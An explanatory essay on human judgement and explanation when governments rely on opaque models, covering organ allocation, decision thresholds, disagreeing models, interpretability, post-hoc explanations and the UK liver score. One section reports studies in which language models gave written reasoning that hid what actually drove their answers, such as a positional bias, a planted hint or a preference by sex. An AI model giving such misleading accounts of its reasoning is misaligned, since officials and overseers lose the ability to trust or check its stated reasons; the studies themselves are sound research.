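# Human judgement and explanation in government decisions that rely on opaque models

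## Government decisions that favour some people over others, and how models enter them

Governments often have to help some people at the expense of others. They choose who receives a donated organ, which families a social worker visits, whom a court detains before trial and how many hours of home care a frail person gets. Officials now make many of these decisions using models, which are formulas or programs that turn facts about a case into a prediction, a score or a category. Some models are simple enough to work through by hand, but with others, neither the officials nor the person affected can tell why that person got a particular result.

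Two patients need the same donor liver. The older patient is 60, has waited longer, and will probably die within a month without a transplant. With one, she can expect about five more years. The younger patient is 30. He could probably survive another year on the list, and a transplant would give him about twenty years. A rule that puts the sickest patient or the longest wait first gives her the liver, while a rule that puts the youngest first or aims for the most years of life gives it to him. Even a lottery, which looks neutral, halves the chances of whichever patient would have won under the rule it replaces. This is a trade-off between people, because doing better for one means doing worse for the other, however the rule is worded.

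According to *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, no single principle for sharing out scarce medical resources has won wide acceptance, and most allocation systems mix several. In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Persad and colleagues consider eight principles and reject both of the rules that favour the older patient. They argue that waiting lists favour well-off people and invite corruption, and that putting the sickest first ignores how well a patient will do afterwards and passes over people who may be worse off later. Other ethicists dispute this.

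### How governments make and defend such choices

A government can publish its criteria in advance, so that everyone can see which rules apply and object to them. These criteria differ between countries. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the intensive care society of Australia and New Zealand put younger patients first when clinical priority was similar, because they had lived through fewer stages of life. Spain's health ministry rejected that criterion as a violation of equal human dignity, as *Systemising triage* recounts. Public bodies seldom draw lots, though the US state of Oregon once did so for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Lottery or Triage?* treats this as a rare example.

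Governments also use calculations to make these decisions. A cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on each good and bad effect of a policy and adds them up. Health bodies often count quality-adjusted life years, in which a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health as a fraction, so that ten years at half health equal five. For the liver, the simplest calculation would compare each patient's expected years with and without a transplant, which gives a gain of about five years for her and about nineteen for him. The United Kingdom's liver score is a calculation of this general kind. But such a calculation can determine who should get the liver only after somebody has decided that years gained are what counts, and that a year is worth the same whoever gets it.

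No list of criteria anticipates every case, so governments leave officials some discretion, and two officials may then treat the same person differently. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describe bureaucracy, with its formal rules and prescribed roles, as partly an answer to this problem. Bureaucracies go wrong too, so they often add protections such as written reasons and a chance to challenge the result. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom they quote, argues that institutions require reasons because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to error. A refusal letter with reasons gives the applicant a claim to contest and the appeal body a claim to check, though nobody expects it to be an accurate report of the official's thought processes.

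### Hand-written rules and learned models

Much government software only applies rules that people wrote. A legislature or agency decides who qualifies for a benefit, and programmers translate the policy into code. Such a program treats like cases alike, and anyone with access to the rules can use them to trace how it reached a result. But it can fail in unusual cases because it considers only the facts its designers thought to ask about. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention a system for deciding who should get a state-funded carer. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that an amputee had none.

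A learned model derives its rule from past records, without anyone writing it down. *Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, uses the example of a public employment office that must choose which job seekers to place on support programmes. Suppose the office holds records on 50,000 past clients. Each record contains some facts (age, schooling, months since the last job) and an outcome, which is whether the person was still out of work a year later. That outcome is the target variable, which the model's builders want it to predict. A learning program starts with arbitrary weights on the facts, compares the resulting predictions with the actual outcomes, and adjusts the weights until the fit stops improving. The program, rather than an official, thus determines how much an extra month out of work counts.

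For a new client, the model produces a score, such as 0.7. If the model is well calibrated, about seven in ten people with that score will still be out of work in a year. To decide who gets help, the office also needs a threshold, a score above which it treats people differently. It might help everyone above 0.6, or it might have 500 places and give them to the people with the 500 highest scores, in which case the budget determines the threshold. A lower threshold reaches more people who need help, but also more who would have found work anyway. Where the model predicts fraud, a lower threshold means investigating more innocent people.

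Accuracy figures can mislead when a model predicts rare events. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who built or managed models for public bodies in five countries. One, a police modeller, had a system for predicting car accidents that looked almost 100% accurate to senior managers because hardly any of its 40 million records involved a crash. When the system predicted an accident, it was right about one time in five.

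The choice of target variable matters at least as much as accuracy. The employment office wants to know whom a programme would help, but its model predicts who will stay unemployed. These may be different people, since a course may do nothing for someone with very poor prospects and a great deal for someone with middling ones. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) count this mismatch among the recurring shortcomings of decisions based on predictions of individual outcomes. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, and what an agency cares about is often hard to measure.

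### Three sources of opacity

A model is opaque when the people who use it, review it or live with its results cannot tell why it gave the output it did. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when a company guards its product or an agency fears that fraudsters will learn what to avoid. The second is lack of technical knowledge, as when a formula is public but the claimant and the caseworker cannot understand it. The third is complexity, because a model may combine so many facts in so many ways that even its developers, with full access to it, cannot trace how it reached a result.

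The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and training or an expert witness helps with lack of knowledge. Neither does much about complexity, so an agency has to choose a simpler model or accept an approximate explanation of the complex one. Hand-written rules can be opaque too, if an agency hides them or writes them in code that only programmers understand. The worry in every case is that an official who cannot tell why a model gave its answer will struggle to justify acting on it.

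An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Some of the modellers whom Veale and colleagues interviewed in late 2016 had deliberately moved towards such models. Two tax agencies had the skills to build more complex systems but often chose not to, because colleagues accepted a model more readily when they could see its logic. A contractor who scored gang members for the risk of knife crime cut the number of variables from 18,000 to eight, after agreeing with the police on a target accuracy of about 75%. Many of the systems in use were logistic regressions, which weigh each fact and add up the results, but agencies also deployed random forests, which pool the answers of many decision trees and are much harder to follow.

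### Where people enter the process, and what they can explain

Before any cases arrive, ministers, officials or an expert committee choose the aim, the target variable and the threshold, and sometimes the weights. Their choices affect everyone, including people whose circumstances they never imagined. Once cases arrive, an official may decide each one personally, treating the score as advice alongside the file and the interview. Alternatively, the model may produce a result first and an official then approves it, perhaps with the power to override it by substituting another. After the decision, a tribunal or a senior official can hear appeals, but only from people who know that something went wrong and have the energy to complain.

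"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must act on or approve a model's output before it takes effect. The term applies both to a caseworker who spends an hour with a family and then glances at a score, and to a clerk who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day. The clerk is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A human-informed decision process is a stricter standard, in which people set the aims and weights, judge individual cases, or both, and can answer for the result. The clerk's approvals might not meet this standard, but an organ-allocation formula whose weights a committee debated in public might, even if no doctor can override it.

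To answer for a result, people need explanations, which come at two levels. A system-level explanation covers how the model works in general: its aim, its data, the factors and their weights, and how often it errs. A decision-level explanation covers why one person received a particular result. The employment office gives a system-level explanation when it publishes its twelve factors and its error rate, and a decision-level explanation when it tells a client that she scored below the threshold mainly because she left her last job only two months ago. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, Leslie (2019) similarly distinguishes transparency about the process of building and using a system from transparency about its outcomes.

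With an interpretable model, anyone who has the weights and the facts of a case can work out the decision-level explanation from the system-level one. With a very complex model, an agency could publish everything about it, including its error rates, and still be unable to explain to a particular client why the decision went against her. Nor can a parliament learn how often the agency makes mistakes from a clear letter to one client.

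### How far public bodies use models now

Official counts of AI in government have risen quickly, but they are a poor measure of how many decisions about people depend on a model, because they include chatbots and translation tools alongside risk scores. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that governments in 35 of 36 member countries used AI somewhere, with data missing for Germany and the United States. Three-quarters of the countries used it in public services. Fewer had controls, with 39% requiring a risk assessment before deployment and 17% keeping an open register of the algorithms in use.

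In the United States, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% rise over the previous year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), using a larger 2024 total, reports 69%. Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact", and more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required risk information. The equivalent category under the Biden administration included systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but the Trump administration narrowed it to systems that are "the principal basis" for one. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the stricter category, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agencies' stated reason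 was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision. A score that an official treats as advice can therefore now escape the extra scrutiny, however much weight the official gives it.

Large language models, which learn from text and produce new text, have spread fastest. The US Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later. The OECD found that 42% of member countries used such systems to write reports or summaries that inform decisions. In Britain, 95% of local councils were using or exploring generative AI in 2025, according to a survey cited in *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026). Interviewees in *Fault Lines* also described council staff secretly pasting case notes into ChatGPT, which official inventories will not record.

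Officials usually answer concerns about these tools by pointing to the person in charge. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that assurance from the US Department of Veterans Affairs about the people who process benefit claims. It also reports a congresswoman's statement that some employees find the technology producing incorrect information. Keeping people in charge costs money, however, and *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported in October that an IT manager at the US Agriculture Department had called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop after staff cuts. He was talking about IT work and tools with minimal privileges under continuous monitoring, so his remark is not evidence that agencies are removing people from decisions about benefits or liberty.

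A language model can play a part in a decision without producing a score, as in British asylum casework. The Home Office, the interior ministry, uses one tool to summarise interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and another to search its information on conditions in particular countries. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers using the summary tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average, and the quality of decisions looked about the same, though the pilot was small. Specialists had first checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. In *Asylum* (2026), a written parliamentary answer, the minister Alex Norris described the tool as an aid that cannot decide a claim.

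A caseworker who relies on a summary of an asylum interview may never learn what it left out. All asylum caseworkers have had the summary tool since April 2026, and specialists no longer check every summary. Open Rights Group campaigns to end the use of AI in immigration decisions. Its report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group found that specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. The Home Office does not tell claimants that software summarised their interviews, so they have no reason to ask for a correction.

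## Why an opaque model makes a decision hard to justify

A person with a bad score from an opaque model has nothing to compare it with, unlike an asylum claimant who found out about the software summary and could at least check it against the interview transcript. The official who relied on the score can do little more to verify it.

After a Wisconsin court convicted Eric Loomis in 2013 on two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, the sentencing judge cited scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and imposed six years in prison. The vendor keeps the software secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it had produced the scores. The state's supreme court let the sentence stand, partly because the judge had weighed the scores alongside other evidence. The legal scholar Tatiana Cutts (2023), in *Supervising Automated Decisions*, argues that courts which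 reason this way have put their faith in the wrong safeguard. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision that burdens one person for the sake of others must rest on reasons that bear on its goal.
2. An official who does not know the reasons behind a prediction cannot tell how much weight it deserves.
3. An official's approval does not supply those reasons.
4. So a decision that depends on an opaque prediction lacks justification, whoever signs it.

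Few people deny that public decisions need reasons, but they disagree about what the reasons have to cover. Someone who loses a lottery for a Medicaid place, for example, gets a reason for holding the lottery but no reason why she in particular lost. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* borrows a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between two complaints about arbitrariness. The first is that decisions are inconsistent, and the second is that the rule has no good reason behind it, as when a coach always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Software can remove the inconsistency and still apply a rule that has no good reason behind it. The second complaint has particular force against a government, because a rejected claimant cannot go to a different one.

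The employment office is the easiest place to test the claim about weight. Suppose the model gives a client a 0.7 chance of still being out of work in a year, and he mentions at interview that he cannot drive. The caseworker should raise the score if the model had no data on licences, but leave it alone if the model already counted the missing licence, since raising it would count the same fact twice. If the score is well calibrated and she knows nothing else about the client, she can take 0.7 as her estimate. But she is there to combine the score with what she learns for herself, and she can only guess how to do that without knowing what the model already counted.

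A model can predict better than unaided officials on average and still be wrong about cases that an experienced person would recognise. Cutts's defence of the claim about approval does not allow for this. Cutts argues that officials should resist the urge to override a tool that predicts better than they do unaided, and that nobody should use one that predicts worse. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, imagine a city where 5% of homes contain a lead hazard. A model that is right about 30% of the homes it picks does six times better than random inspection, yet it is wrong about the other 70%. An inspector who could spot some of those mistakes would improve on the model, but to do so she would need to know why it had picked each house, which she cannot tell if the model is opaque. Experiments, such as those on American judges, can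 test whether officials manage this in practice.

An overseer can also undermine the reasons for which a model was chosen. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider a ministry that chooses a model partly to encourage certain groups to improve their qualifications, but whose caseworkers just try to get as many people as possible into jobs. In their simulation on a standard dataset, overseers changed the overall results significantly even though they could depart from only a limited number of recommendations.

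### The value choice inside a threshold

A caseworker could at least ask about the ministry's aims. A threshold reflects a judgement about how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another, but the caseworker usually sees only a number or a red flag.

Take the lead inspections again. Let p be the probability that a home has a hazard, C_false the cost of a needless inspection and C_miss the cost of a missed hazard. If the city inspects, it wastes its effort with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays away, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Inspecting is the better choice when

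(1 − p) × C_false ≤ p × C_miss,

which rearranges to p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss). The right-hand side is the threshold:

t = C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) credits this result to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The result assumes that the probabilities are accurate, that correct decisions cost nothing and that each kind of mistake costs the same whoever suffers it.

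Given a threshold, the formula also gives the ratio of C_miss to C_false. If the city inspects every home above t = 0.1, then C_miss is nine times C_false. Suppose 100 homes each have a 10% chance of a hazard. Inspecting them all means about 90 needless visits, and inspecting none means about 10 missed hazards. The two are equally bad only if one missed hazard is as bad as nine needless visits. At a threshold of 0.5 the two mistakes count equally. At 0.2 C_miss is four times C_false, the ratio that *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) uses for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe chemotherapy.

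Data cannot show that nine is the right ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to donor kidneys, where the choice is whether to offer a kidney in the normal order or outside it. It specifies seven cost ratios in advance, from a tenth to nine, which move the threshold from 0.91 down to 0.1. Public agencies could also specify their ratios in advance, but often the budget sets the threshold instead. If the employment office's 500 places run out at a score of 0.6, the office is acting as though wasting a place were one and a half times as bad as leaving out someone who needed it, though probably nobody there has ever said so.

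Choosing the "most accurate" model does not avoid the problem because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, ordinary accuracy treats wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend and failing to predict it as equally bad. Prisons in Catalonia have used a model called RisCanvi since 2009 to help staff advise on parole and sentence conditions. It is a logistic regression that uses 43 facts about a prisoner to predict whether he will return to prison on a new sentence within five years. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), Singh and Castillo tested it on 1,881 people released in 2019. It was right about 72% of them, but it wrongly predicted a return for 5% of those who stayed out and missed 84% of those who went back. A more complex model, which an outside audit had recommended as a replacement, was right about 64% of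 them. It wrongly predicted a return for 47% of those who stayed out and missed 12% of those who went back.

On these figures, for every thousand people released, the replacement would wrongly mark about 294 more people as dangerous and miss about 209 fewer reoffenders. That is an improvement only if missing a reoffender is at least 1.4 times as bad as wrongly marking someone as dangerous. A prison service that simply kept the more accurate model would be deciding how to weigh these two errors without realising it.

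### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when officials have agreed on the costs, the data may not settle which model they should use. Two models that are each wrong about 10 people in 100 might be wrong about the same ten. If they are wrong about entirely different people, they disagree about twenty. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) gives the example of a hospital patient whom one model might rate as low risk and an equally good model as high risk. The first rating would lead to monitoring and the second to intensive care.

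The most natural defence of an opaque model, that it is accurate, is weaker when an equally accurate model would have made a different decision. An official who cites accuracy to justify refusing an applicant has given a reason that equally supports the other model, which would have accepted the applicant. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in college admissions, motivated by this problem, that randomly assigned which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer saw.

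The number of people this affects varies. Singh and Castillo built 78 simple models for Catalonia, all close to the best they could find on both accuracy and equal treatment of groups. The weights differed widely between models, but all 78 gave the same answer for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, and two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. The prison service's choice of model could therefore change the answer for about three in ten prisoners. Singh and Castillo suspect that their requirements limited the range of models. For instance, they required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a score. Earlier studies, including some on COMPAS data, found more disagreement.

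An exam's pass mark also divides people who barely differ, but examiners can at least defend the questions. An agency using an opaque commercial product may be unable to find out which of its cases could easily have been decided differently. Interpretability lets officials see where models disagree and decide what to do about it, although it doesn't remove the disagreement, since all 78 Catalan models were simple enough to follow by hand.

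When models disagree, the usual remedy is to average them, but the average is harder to explain than any single model. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, because doubt should favour the defendant. In their test, this method classified 71% of people correctly. It wrongly flagged 28% of those who stayed out of prison and missed 31% of those who returned. They defend it only for decisions that punish, and they accept that it misses more people who reoffend than some alternatives. Disagreement can also be useful because, according to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), an agency with many equally accurate models can choose the fairest one without losing accuracy.

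### Interpretable models and their price

The most direct way to give officials reasons is to use a model they can follow. Singh and Castillo's models are scoring systems, in which each fact about a prisoner adds a whole number of points and a total above a cut-off means high risk. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop the technique, has long argued that governments should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of using black boxes and trying to explain them afterwards.

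The standard objection to requiring simple models is that they are less accurate. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, writes in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that the hardest models to understand will often be the most useful when many influences interact, as in much of public policy. If so, requiring a simple model so that officials can explain their decisions could mean detaining more harmless people or missing more sick ones.

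In Catalonia, the scoring systems were almost as accurate as the complex model that the auditors preferred. They averaged 70.0% balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's success rates among people who went back to prison and people who did not, compared with 70.7% for the complex model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two other comparisons. Opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin in 16 drug research tasks, and a study of real policy problems found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the methods that search for the sparsest models took much longer to train. Longer training burdens the agency's computers, which is better than burdening the people the agency judges.

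Making a model simple enough to read sometimes makes it less accurate. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, estimated how raising the school leaving age in Australia would affect different people. When they simplified their model enough to read it, the error rose to a level they considered unacceptable. Their task was harder than predicting an outcome, because they had to estimate how much a policy would change one, and nobody ever observes the same person both with and without the policy. There seems to be no general rule for how much accuracy a simpler model loses. An agency can build both a simple and an opaque model on its own data and publish the difference in accuracy, so that people can debate whether being able to read the model is worth the loss.

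### Explanations after the fact

An agency that keeps the complex model can try to explain its results afterwards. Feature-attribution methods divide the credit for a score among the facts that went into it. LIME, one of the best known, feeds the model many slightly altered versions of a case and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP, another, adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one moves the score. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a small change to the facts that would have changed the result.

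These methods can give very different answers about a single case. For example, a hypothetical model selects benefit claims for checking. It gives most claims a score of 0.2, but gives 0.8 to any claim where the claimant has recently moved house, has irregular earnings, or both. The agency checks every claim that scores above 0.6, and a woman with both features asks why it picked hers.

- A method that removes one fact at a time finds that taking away the move leaves the score at 0.8, and so does taking away the earnings. It gives neither fact any credit.
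- SHAP finds that whichever fact comes first adds 0.6 and whichever comes second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 0.3.
- A counterfactual explanation says that she would have escaped the check if she had stayed put and also had regular earnings.

All three are correct by their own definitions, but none addresses whether moving house is a good reason to suspect someone. An agency that wanted to deny that it penalises people for moving house could truthfully publish the first.

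Explanations of real models also contradict each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with data scientists and a comparison of six explanation methods on eight kinds of model and four datasets. It concludes that practitioners have no principled way to resolve the contradictions and may be relying on misleading explanations. These methods replace a complicated model with a simple one that imitates it near a particular case. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that no single method can imitate the model faithfully for every choice of what counts as "near", so better engineering will not fully solve the problem.

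*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. This is plausible for a professional looking for mistakes, who can recheck a case when the explanation seems odd. A claimant is worse placed, because if her decision letter gives the wrong reason, she may use her only appeal to contest a fact that made no difference.

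Counterfactuals suit her better, provided they involve things she could change. Amarasinghe and colleagues contrast advice to reduce a debt with advice to be ten years younger. Anyone who can run the model can also test a counterfactual without seeing the code, by changing the fact and looking at the new score.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Many language models write out a "chain of thought", a series of steps in ordinary English, before they give an answer. These steps seem to offer a way round all this because they can look very much like the written reasons that public law expects from an official, but they may not have influenced the answer.

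The reasoning a model writes out, called its chain of thought, often does not reflect how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right option was always in the same position. The models began to favour that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave other reasons for the option they had picked. In another experiment, researchers inserted a suggested answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The paper notes other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. Barez and colleagues also found that 217 of 1,000 recent papers treated chains of thought as a true account of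 how a model had reached its answer.

A more favourable picture comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that an honest explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas, and then had other models predict the answers to slightly different questions, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

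(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation cuts the observer's error rate by 30% (0.09 / 0.30). Across the 18 models, this reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those written by a different, stronger model, so they seem to contain some information that outsiders lack.

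Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, though, were so misleading that every observer predicted wrongly. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The principle cannot explain this second answer, but a preference for saving women would explain both. An official who read only the first explanation would have seen a respectable principle and no sign that sex had mattered.

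Larger models may explain themselves better, but the evidence conflicts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether the edits that models proposed as explanations changed their answers, and found that each doubling in model size raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

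Looking inside the model has not yet solved the problem either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. The agent did no better than one that saw only the transcript. Training models to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of case.

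As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with access to the model can edit the input and see what happens. An agency that wants to know whether nationality affected a recommendation should therefore change the nationality in the file and run it again, rather than ask the model. One rerun is not enough, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this problem for tests of faithfulness generally. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 answers to each prompt.

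### Whether accuracy or a good policy can replace reasons

Human officials are opaque too, and often less accurate than models. Cutts describes a 1943 study in which Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 American college freshmen. One was a formula that used only school rank and an aptitude score. The other was the judgement of counsellors who had interviewed the students and seen many more test results. The formula did slightly better. School rank and the aptitude score accounted for 31% of the variation in the students' grades but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions, so the counsellors had relied on those two numbers more heavily than the grades justified. If a judge or social worker reasons like this, it seems odd to hold software to a higher standard.

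The usual reply, from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, is that a model in government replaces a bureaucracy's procedures, not a single human mind. Even if an official's written reasons are a rationalisation, other people can check them, and the official can change the decision in response to a new fact. This reply does not show that the old procedures worked, and people may reasonably prefer an opaque model where it would make better decisions than those procedures did.

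The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody knows. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. When knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing may be a better guide than a plausible explanation, and patients may die if a doctor rejects a more accurate tool because it is opaque. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black boxes acting on their own, but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

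Taking aspirin differs from relying on an opaque policy model partly because the patient and the doctor want the same thing. Coyle makes this point about diagnosis, where accuracy serves everyone, and contrasts it with most public policy, where interests compete. A model's accuracy is also limited to the variable it predicts. A trial can show that aspirin relieves pain, which is the purpose of taking it, but a test of the employment model shows only that it predicts unemployment, not who would benefit from a course.

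Cutts accepts much of London's position. In the chapter's summary, Cutts condemns opaque software in general, but the detailed argument is narrower and depends on what the software predicts. When it predicts a medical outcome or a DNA match, Cutts holds that officials may rely on it without knowing the reasons for its output, provided statistical tests show that its errors are no more frequent and no worse distributed than those of unaided people. The example is TrueAllele, secret software that analyses mixed DNA samples. A Pennsylvania murder defendant objected that outside scientists could not examine it, and the appeal court answered that they could still test whether it worked.

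According to Cutts, predictions of what a person will do are different because people should have a chance to avoid a burden by choosing well. The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who imagines a city that must dig up hazardous waste. The digging endangers residents, so officials have to fence the site and warn people to stay indoors. A score that predicts misconduct also exposes people to harm, and some of them cannot avoid it. The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire from 2005, counts a family history of substance abuse and, for women only, sexual abuse in childhood. It was meant to identify patients who needed closer observation, but some doctors have used it to refuse pain relief, even though patients had no choice about being abused. Cutts therefore requires that a prediction about conduct rest only on the person's own past actions, and that the person could have known what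 those actions might lead to.

This rule would exclude age and employment prospects from every risk score, and it would also rule out much ordinary sentencing, as Cutts acknowledges. It suits punishment better than help, since an employment office that considered only its clients' past choices would help the wrong people. An agency could check whether a secret tool follows the rule by changing the inputs and watching the score, so even here the objection is more to untested software than to software that nobody can read.

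Another line of defence is to justify the policy instead of each result separately. Legislators, for example, do not explain to each taxpayer why the rate is right for him. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr defend a position of this kind for American agencies, arguing that an agency has given the reasons that matter if it explains what its model is for, how it was built and tested, and why it serves the goal better than the alternatives. On this view, each result is justified because the policy is, as in a fair lottery.

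That works well when anyone can check how the policy applies to a particular person, as when a taxpayer multiplies his income by the tax rate. With an opaque model, he learns that the policy does well on average but cannot tell whether it went wrong for him, perhaps because of a mistyped date or a form with no box for his situation. The Catalan results add another difficulty, because a policy of using an accurate model would have justified any of the 78 models, including those that gave a particular prisoner the opposite result. A government might still accept this for small or easily reversed decisions. It is much harder to accept for detention, and the law often requires reasons in the individual case anyway.

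Some scholars see an advantage in using models, since a program needs a precise objective and officials would have to say what they are trying to achieve. Coyle doubts this would be entirely welcome, because political compromises often hold when nobody spells them out. People who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or reform can still agree on sentencing guidelines, and a government can lend to struggling businesses without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get its money back. Having to choose one of these aims for a model to optimise would reopen the disagreement.

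Coyle's main example suggests that leaving aims unstated can also do harm. When the pandemic cancelled school exams in the United Kingdom, officials used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. It relied mostly on each school's results in earlier years, so the best pupils at weak schools lost out, while grades in small classes, which are common in private schools, were not adjusted. Officials wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly beforehand, and Coyle thinks statisticians might have warned them if they had. After several days of protest, the government went back to the teachers' grades.

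Keeping grades stable conflicted with being fair to individual pupils, even if nobody mentioned it, and the algorithm resolved the conflict in favour of stable grades. A vague law at least lets an official treat an unusual case differently, which a fixed formula does not. If legislators cannot agree on what a decision is for, that is a reason to leave it to people who can hear each case rather than let a programmer choose the objective.

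## Liver transplants in the United Kingdom: ranking patients by predicted benefit

The objective of the score that ranks liver patients in the United Kingdom came from a working group, not a programmer. In November 2013 the group began comparing ways of offering livers to adults, to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later it recommended offering each liver to the patient who would gain most from it. This history comes from *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the current policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation. The scheme began on 20 March 2018 and ranks patients by a Transplant Benefit Score.

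Before then, each transplant centre had an early claim on livers from its own zone, and its doctors chose the patient. A simple formula based on a few blood tests measured how ill each patient was. The new scheme compares patients across the whole country and offers the liver to a named person. There are too few livers for everyone who needs one. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 815 people were on the list on 1 April 2023 and another 1,148 joined over the following year. In that time, 884 of them received a transplant.

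### From two predictions to a ranking

The score covers adults and larger children waiting for a planned transplant, and it ranks them only for livers from donors who were brain-dead but whose hearts were still beating. Patients who will die soon without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time. After them come children with a liver cancer called hepatoblastoma and several other small groups. When a liver reaches the planned list, the software chooses between two groups at random. Nine times in ten it chooses people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, whom the score ranks. Otherwise it chooses people with less common conditions, known as variant syndromes, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. These odds match each group's share of people joining the list.

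For each patient of suitable blood group and weight, the software predicts how long the patient would live with the donated liver and how long without a transplant. The score is the difference, in days. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, while the policy in force since October 2025 lists 16 and six. These facts include the patient's age, disease and blood tests, the size and number of any tumours, and the donor's age, diabetes and cause of death.

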